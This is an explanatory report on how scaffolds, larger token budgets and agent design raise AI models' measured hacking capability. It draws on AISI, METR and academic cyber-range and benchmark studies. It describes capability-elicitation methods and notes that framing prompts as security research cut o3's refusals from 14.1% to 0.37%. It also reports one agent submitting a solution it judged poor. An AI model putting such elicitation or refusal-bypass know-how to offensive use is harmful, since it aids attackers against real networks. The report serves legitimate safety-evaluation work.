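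With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and on 28 of them it succeeded in all five tries. By the stricter measure of obtaining every critical asset, it succeeded on only nine networks, even with the five tries combined.

This success depended on the model as well as the code. Caldera, an existing attack tool with more than 1,000 prepared actions but no language model, was largely unable to complete the attacks. When Singer and colleagues replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller actions that mirrored Incalmo's own library, ten different models failed on all ten networks in the trial. With the broad tasks restored, all ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on six to nine of the networks. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the model plan in larger steps.

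The prepared code still did work that the models could not do reliably. In one experiment, copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over all five kinds of task from the code, and the system failed on all three networks tried. When a copy took over only the task of moving between computers, the system succeeded on all three.

The difference between 3 and 37 networks thus fits the definition of an elicitation gap, but human experts supplied part of the skill when they wrote the code. Anthropic, which worked with Carnegie Mellon University on the project, says that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that attacking real networks would require new tools. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The result is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker benefits whether the skill is in the model or the toolkit, and Singer and colleagues released their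 code publicly.

Later models need less help from purpose-built toolkits such as Incalmo. In a comparison published by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools stopped before finding any targets. It got further with Incalmo, but the toolkit identified the weakness for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable software itself, using only standard tools.

### One model in two scaffolds

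The tests of Naptime, Palisade's agent and Incalmo all compared a carefully built scaffold with a plain one. By 2025, developers were selling capable general-purpose coding agents, so testers also had to choose between good scaffolds. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these scaffolds on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Agents had to find a flaw without being told what it was, exploit one from a description, or patch one, with up to three attempts at each task.

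Two models ran both in their developer's coding agent and in a custom agent, which simply sent raw commands to a machine equipped with security tools:

| Model and scaffold | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3, custom agent | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

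Neither type of scaffold was consistently better. The custom agent exploited more flaws with Claude and fewer with OpenAI's o3, but each difference was only four tasks out of 40. The Claude comparison is also slightly uneven, because the custom agent used Claude with extended reasoning. The patching results are much clearer, with the coding agents ahead by 11 tasks for Claude and 22 for o3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that purpose-built tools for reading and editing files help with patching but may add needless complexity when writing exploits. o3 found five new flaws when run in Codex CLI and none when run in the custom agent, so a developer that tested it only in the custom agent would have missed this ability.

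The scaffold also affected o3's rate of refusal on safety grounds, which was 14.1% in Codex CLI and 0.37% in the custom agent, whose prompt presented the work as legitimate security research. Codex CLI still exploited more flaws, so its advantage in skill may have been larger than the gap in scores.

Comparisons like these need tasks that the models still fail. GPT-4 Turbo's 100% on the buffer overflow tests left a better scaffold no room to improve the score, and the 95% on InterCode-CTF left four tasks unsolved. Researchers moved on to harder sets, such as *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which has 40 tasks from professional competitions. *CyberGym* (2025) draws on flaws in real software, and the best pairing of model and agent initially succeeded on 22.0% of its tasks. New models soon did better on these sets too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat all earlier models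 on 37 of the Cybench tasks, whether it had 1, 10 or 30 tries. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models were doing well on many existing benchmarks by May 2026.

ExploitGym is harder still. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a limit of two hours per task and common defences switched off.

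These scores provide little evidence about the effect of scaffolds, because each model ran in only one, usually its developer's own coding agent. There was also plenty of room for better elicitation, since each agent had a single attempt and no specialised tools for analysing flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for its predecessor. In its logs, it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. A scaffold that made it keep trying might have raised its score, but the study did not test one.

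The scoring rule also lowers the totals, because it counts a success only if the agent used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in all, and GPT-5.5 captured 210. The rule makes sense for comparing models on a specific skill, but the higher figures may be more relevant for estimating danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

An attacker can also use more than one model. *CyberGym* had reported that different agents had complementary strengths, and the same was true here. A simple scaffold that ran both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on every task and kept any working attack would have solved 186 tasks, 29 more than the better model alone. The two models had 91 of those successes in common.

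## How far does extra computation raise hacking scores?

Anyone with enough money can give an existing agent a larger token budget, without the expertise needed to build an agent like Naptime or Incalmo. In 2026, AISI published a series of studies, mostly using simple agents, on how much a larger budget raises hacking scores.

### From 10 million tokens to 50 million

Testers cap tokens, turns, time or spending to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025, the caps seemed to have little effect on scores. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and could not plan far ahead, so their scores soon levelled off as runs got longer. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this no longer held for the newest models.

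AISI did the work with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each tested models released in November 2025 and earlier models on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of command and output. Both used some form of context compaction.

Larger token budgets raised the scores of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. They made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In the 71-task suite that AISI's researchers later analysed, 8% would be only about six tasks. But the tasks solved with the larger budget included some of the harder ones, which matter most when a tester judges whether a model is dangerous.

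AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models, but a scaffold better suited to the older models might have narrowed that difference. AISI ran enough attempts to show that scores rose with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

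### Why each further gain costs more

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per attempt, but doubling again from 50 million requires 50 million extra tokens for the same 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

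A single run under AISI's 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average. Testing gets expensive because testers have to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable estimate.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which studies tasks other than hacking, suggests one reason for the logarithmic pattern. It measures performance in Elo, a rating based on how often one competitor beats another. The paper proves that if an agent makes many independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best one, its rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. In its experiments, agents working in one long session improved no faster than this after their first few context compactions. A very long run may therefore achieve little more than a series of fresh starts. On one packing puzzle, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones when each setup used 100 million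 tokens in total.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest way to use a model, but it does not show the most the model can do. An attacker who wants to get into one particular system may be willing to spend well above that budget.

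### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. It must explore the network, steal passwords, move between computers and figure out how unfamiliar programs work.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 out of 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off at that point. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

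The 59% appears to be a relative gain. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the 100-million-token runs that AISI reported in April, about 1.6 times its earlier average of 9.8. The average share of the attack it completed rose from 31% to 50%, a gain of 19 percentage points.

Counting steps can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The best run in Folkerts and colleagues' study completed 22 of 32 steps, but they estimated that those steps would take a human expert only 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Such estimates are uncertain, as AISI's later posts put the total at 20 hours.

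In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, completed an average of 22 steps per run, and was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. It failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment.

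A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, supplied by Anthropic, had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. This improvement does not count towards the elicitation gap because the model itself had changed. The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" could be due to chance, though the first completions of "Cooling Tower" suggest a real improvement.

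The samples were even smaller for some other models. AISI ran four of the older ones 10 or 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million. One unusually good or bad run out of five can noticeably shift the average, so those models' curves are less certain at higher token budgets.

"The Last Ones" is also easier to attack than many real networks because it has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off security alerts. This may exaggerate the value of a large token budget in particular, since a failed attempt on the range only uses up tokens. On a monitored network, each failure also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack and shut it out.

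### Measuring the whole curve

A single score at 10 million tokens does not show whether the agent would have gone on improving. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, and calculated the share of attempts that had succeeded by every smaller budget. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the formula is

S(t) = (number of attempts that succeeded within t tokens) ÷ (number of attempts)

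The researchers use the term "cumulative success curve" for a graph of the share of an agent's attempts that have succeeded by each token count. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, of which three succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens, and two fail. The curve rises to 20% at 3 million tokens, 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million. AISI's later post uses the broader term "capability curve" for any graph of an agent's score against its compute budget.

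The method needs only one set of long runs to give a score for every shorter budget, but it assumes that an agent uses its first 10 million tokens the same way whether or not more are available.

McFadyen and colleagues raised models' scores with three simple, general-purpose interventions: much larger token budgets, context compaction and repeated submissions. In their main experiment, extra tokens greatly improved results on hard mathematics and expert questions. Increasing software engineering budgets beyond those testers already use helped much less. For hacking, they reused data from earlier AISI runs with large budgets and compaction. In those runs, ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models attempted "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million.

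On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the standard for improvement was low. McFadyen and colleagues measured each model's growth over the last doubling of the budget and counted its curve as rising if that growth, projected over a tenfold increase in tokens, came to at least one percentage point. Each model made 355 attempts (71 × 5), so two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens were enough. The finding shows that scores had not levelled off by 50 million tokens, but not that much larger budgets would bring large gains.

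Three of the five models were still improving on "The Last Ones" at the largest budget, while the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seems to have reached steps it could not complete. The later version of Mythos Preview, the newest model, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

In all these runs, the scaffold told the agent whether it had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. This feedback is realistic for a capture-the-flag task, but less so for a theft from a company network, where nobody confirms that the agent has taken the right data. McFadyen and colleagues had no hacking runs without this feedback, so they could not measure how much it helped.

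### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency, and estimate each separately. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded, because one success could be luck.

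On the capture-the-flag tasks, their estimates imply the following changes from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty:

| Kind of progress | What it measures | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Chance that a task is within the model's reach | +49 percentage points |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeed, on tasks within reach | +22 percentage points |
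| Efficiency | Tokens written to solve a task within reach | About 75% fewer |

Reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks. The efficiency figure compares somewhat different sets of tasks, because newer models can solve more tasks. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. McFadyen and colleagues concluded that progress across all their benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability, but the efficiency gain in hacking was also large.

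Efficiency has apparently kept improving. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests of attacks on real software and devices, successful runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were much cheaper than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token.

Newer models score higher on average, but according to AISI they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A tester therefore cannot assume that a newer model will solve every task an older one solved.

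### Why newer models gain more

Newer models gain more from each extra token, at least on hacking tasks that they do not already solve easily. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with extra tokens once it had started solving tasks. The models' order by steepness almost matched their order by release date, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

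The most likely explanation is that newer models keep working productively for longer. Suppose that, in every 10 million tokens, an older model has a 50% chance of getting permanently stuck and a newer one has a 10% chance. After 50 million tokens, only 3% of the older model's unfinished runs will still be making progress, compared with 59% of the newer model's. Both models use the same number of tokens, but the older one wastes most of them. These numbers are invented, but they fit AISI's description of how older models failed.

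Tests of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showed that a large token budget does not guarantee progress. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described runs of up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to plan and carry out a long attack. AISI also had not tuned its setup to these models, so a better scaffold might have taken them further.

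The advantage of newer models disappears on tasks that are too easy for them. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so more tokens could not have raised its score. A tester who used only those tasks would wrongly conclude that the token budget no longer mattered.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

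In July, AISI compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the tokens an agent needs. The data covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR. For each task, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI also gives a rougher guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Going from an hour to a week therefore multiplies the tokens by roughly 1,000 in the guide, but by only 13 to 40 under the fitted law, counting a week as 40 hours.

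The power law helps explain why scores rise smoothly with budget. Each increase lets models complete slightly longer tasks. If a benchmark's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget adds a similar number of completed tasks, which produces the straight line that AISI observed. The slope of that line then depends partly on which tasks the testers chose.

Individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend. The data also cover only tasks that some agent solved, so they cannot show how many tokens the unsolved tasks would need, or whether any number would be enough.

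AISI estimated that the most capable models had an 80% time horizon on hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the power law suggests that a budget 20 times larger would extend the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon grew about sevenfold, so agents must often fail for other reasons.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite was estimated at 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, it reached 14 hours by extending the fitted curve beyond its data. AISI wrote in May that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate horizons. Many of the human times are also experts' estimates, since AISI had timed people on only slightly more than a third of the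 tasks.

AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. With that cap, it estimated in February that the frontier time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. But a fixed budget can still skew the comparison if newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that seemed to double every four months on the smaller budget would double every two and a half months on the larger one.

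### A better-defended network

AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones". AISI had deliberately built a route for attackers into the earlier range but left this out of Zero Energy, so an agent had to find its own way through. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their hacking safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news analysis of the test, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

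These results partly address the objection that AISI had tested agents only on weakly defended networks. The new range had automated security controls, but no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9 also notes that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. AISI cautioned that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A curve of progress against tokens, like those for "The Last Ones", would help show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had stalled or had run out of budget.

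## Do purpose-built scaffolds still help the newest models?

Naptime and Palisade's agent produced their large gains with models released in 2023 and 2024. Developers now train models to reason step by step, use tools and recover from errors, which is much of what those scaffolds supplied. If training now provides the same benefits, a tester who runs a new model in a simple scaffold may miss very little of what it can do.

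### Training against scaffolding in 2024

In 2024, METR compared the benefit of better scaffolds with the benefit of post-training, the later training that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions and use tools. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which were mostly programming, server repair and general questions and included only two hacking tasks.

In a basic agent that could run commands and Python code, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. METR then revised the scaffold's prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose to 38%.

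That 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could have been anything from nothing to about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. Bad scaffolding could easily lower performance, though. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

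METR still expected substantial further gains to be possible. It had left out many obvious techniques, and its tasks allowed only one submission, with no feedback. That ruled out scaffolds that learn from failed attempts, an approach that has been very useful in hacking. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the benefit of post-training may be overstated.

### Commercial coding agents against METR's own

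By 2026, companies had put far more work into coding agents than METR could put into its scaffolds, so some readers doubted METR's time horizons. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier ones from ReAct and Triframe. Triframe is METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

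METR used bootstrapping to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. It drew many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and redid the comparison in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were nearly even. Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in only 14.5%, which favoured Triframe somewhat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

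METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens per task because its score had not clearly levelled off at 8 million. The estimated time horizon barely changed. METR also read the records of tasks on which the commercial agents had done much worse. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

Because Triframe is more complicated than Codex, the GPT-5 result shows only that a commercial agent had no clear advantage over another well-made scaffold, not that scaffolding had stopped mattering. METR also thought that small changes, such as prompting the commercial agents not to give up early, might make them moderately better.

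*AgencyBench* (2026) got a different result for Opus 4.5, which performed 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent kit than in the benchmark's general scaffold. But this comparison covered only ten scenarios, and a weak general scaffold would produce the same gap as a very good commercial one.

### A controlled comparison on general tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that scaffolds still matter. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner, an actor and a rater took turns. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out in a fresh session.

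These were the scores on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that hit a particular software fault:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

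Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This held within the Claude family on the 53 easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of any model, at 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap was about 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

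The 28-point gap probably overstates how much the scaffold's structure helped Opus. The software fault affected Claude models only in the two scaffolds with planners, and if the affected runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. ReAct also lacked a text editor and had a web browser instead of a search tool. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, and Opus's scores in them were within 2 points of each other. Haiku's scores in those two scaffolds differed by 26 points, so structure clearly did matter for the weakest model.

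Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. Most users of a strong model would leave reasoning on, and a separate planning step may help less when the model can plan in its own reasoning. The comparison shows that a tester can badly underestimate a recent model by choosing the wrong setup, but it doesn't show that elaborate scaffolds would add 28 points to a model running normally.

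### Hacking tests with the model held fixed

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. It solved the most tasks, 15, in both Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding agents. It solved the fewest, 7, in CAI, a framework built for security work, although CAI also had the tightest limits, at 100 turns and $10 per run.

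Specialisation did help on some tasks. GCAI, a small security scaffold, solved only ten tasks, but these included two that both general agents failed, and it solved each of those two in less than four minutes. An AI model had written GCAI by repeatedly editing its code and keeping the changes that raised its score on Cybench training tasks.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran four scaffolds side by side. Together, the four solved 17 tasks without communicating and 19 when they could post findings to a shared folder. The two extra tasks could be luck, and this setup cost $5,480, enough for three full runs of Codex.

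Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the model, so they have an interest in showing that their combined system works. They had less reason to want their own scaffolds to lose to Claude Code and Codex. They also deliberately chose a model of middling ability, because a frontier model would solve the easier tasks in any scaffold and narrow the differences. The range from 7 to 15 is therefore a poor guide to how much scaffolds help the newest models.

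### Is there an unused reserve of capability?

Some researchers believe that current models can do much more than anyone has yet got them to do. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release. Companies now move on to the next model before they have fully explored the current one, so the most capable models are also the least studied. On this view, nobody being able to name untapped abilities today is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody could have described today's techniques three years ago.

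Others think the reserve of untapped skill has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks and brings out most of the easily reached skill on tasks like those in training. When a recent model fails to fix a difficult bug, the usual reason seems to be that it has not understood the code, and a scaffold can't help much with that. A prompt or toolkit written for one kind of task may help more, but then part of the skill comes from the person who wrote it.

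The sceptics allow for two exceptions. Models may underperform on messy real-world tasks where success is hard to check, because developers have trained them less on such tasks. Very large computing budgets might also bring out abilities that would otherwise first appear in models released six to twelve months later.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, an older model in the best available scaffold did not match newer ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold, and scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 from 73.2% to 77.6%. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the older model's score by up to 20 points and the newer models' scores by up to about 4, though differences also tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

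*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that in machine-learning engineering, a basic coding agent with a stronger model tends to close the lead that a specialised scaffold had given a weaker one. Its explanation is that developers fit a model to coding agents once, during post-training, so users no longer need to build a scaffold to fit the model.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) also found less room for improvement with stronger models. A capable model wrote scaffolds for weaker ones to use on questions about what people believe and intend. The best scaffold raised accuracy from 49% to 91%. Much of the gain came from ordinary code that answered questions by fixed rules. With stronger models, a scaffold had to intervene more selectively, because it could replace correct answers with wrong ones.

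But training may not be able to give a model everything a scaffold provides. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model that can carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be too small to do the whole procedure by itself. In its experiments, models trained to imitate the complete procedure failed to match it, even with more data and longer training. The experiments do not show that this limit applies to frontier models on practical tasks.

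*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also provides direct evidence from a recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It added a small procedure called stop-and-report to a general agent running the model. Average scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and on a maze test, but the effects on command-line tasks were small and mixed. This fits the idea that scaffolds can still add more on tasks further from a model's training. However, an earlier study by the same researchers found that a better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the choice of agent.

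### How a new model compares with a new scaffold

Recent gains between generations of models have been larger than most of the scaffold effects above. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

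The change was even sharper on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's one unfinished run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

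Constantin reports that, according to AISI, the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A model that can make tools as it works has less need for a ready-made toolkit like Incalmo.

However, AISI was comparing models rather than scaffolds, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have broken in with such a toolkit. If it would have, the ability was within attackers' reach a generation earlier than the test suggested.

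### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different baselines. Naptime gave tools to a model that had none, and Palisade fixed an agent that cut off its own output. In 2026, METR compared scaffolds that already worked well. Fixing a problem like missing tools or a faulty agent can still raise a new model's score a great deal, but improving a scaffold that already works well seems to raise it much less.

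Whether a purpose-built scaffold helps also depends on the task. Developers train models heavily on software work at a command line, where a simple loop is now often enough. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, with wide margins of error. Scores can still vary when the ranking is stable, and a safety threshold depends on the score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that on CORE-Bench, the scaffold CORE-Agent was less accurate than general coding agents using the same models. CORE-Agent also led the models to use different methods. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 resorted to reading images at a rate of 62% in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code.

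The lack of human involvement may explain why coding agents that programmers value did not extend METR's time horizons. People usually check on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work, but METR's tasks allow no human input. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered to do further work, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 completed its plan, realised that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person watching could have told it to try something else, so an autonomous test may understate what a skilled user can do with the same agent.

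Finally, some scaffolds are fitted to the test. Rules that answer one kind of question, or code edits kept because they raised a Cybench score, may be useless on other tasks. But an attacker with a single target can fit a scaffold to it in the same way, and doesn't need the scaffold to work on anything else.

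## Are there similar gains in biology, chemistry, persuasion and AI research?

Most of the evidence so far comes from hacking and software, where an agent can usually find out quickly whether something worked. Pre-release tests also cover biology, chemistry and AI research, and some evaluators study persuasion. Researchers have run fewer elicitation experiments in these fields, and the results are more mixed.

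### Larger budgets outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison. In their main experiment, they gave six models large token budgets on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gain between the budget that published evaluations usually allow and the largest budget in the study. Where usual budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest usual budget.

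| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are less certain than they look. Each has a spread of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

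AISI states that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is more than the small gains described above because AISI started from a lower budget. One million tokens is close to the smallest usual budget for TerminalBench and a sixteenth of the largest for SWE-Bench Pro, so AISI's figure includes gains that published evaluations with generous budgets already capture. Testers who cap every attempt at 1 million tokens to save money may therefore miss a lot, though those who allow 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro will miss little by stopping there.

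On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual token budget is tiny, yet a much larger one barely improved scores. A model responds to medical conversations, and a second model grades the responses against criteria written by physicians. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens.

### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

According to AISI, extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. At first sight, this explanation fits hacking, mathematics and HealthBench.

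In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the scaffold reported scores to the model. The larger budget added 0.5 points to HealthBench scores with this feedback and 0.1 without it. If scores were flat only because models could not tell good answers from bad ones, the larger budget should have helped more in the runs with feedback. The models may also have lacked the medical knowledge to improve, or the grader may not have recognised better answers.

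A check can also be used to choose among finished answers, and on HealthBench this could improve results considerably. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above roughly the median. One long attempt succeeded 50% of the time, while the best of ten shorter attempts with the same total budget succeeded 78% of the time. Achieving this gain requires a way to identify the best answer. Without feedback, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could do much of the selection on some benchmarks.

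Two other results suggest that the gains don't depend only on whether a model can check its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 8.3 points even when models had no tools or feedback, and feedback raised the gain to 15.5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could run code to test their work, yet almost doubling the largest usual budget barely helped. Checking is of little use when a model has no new answers to try, and in 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback, the attempt ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

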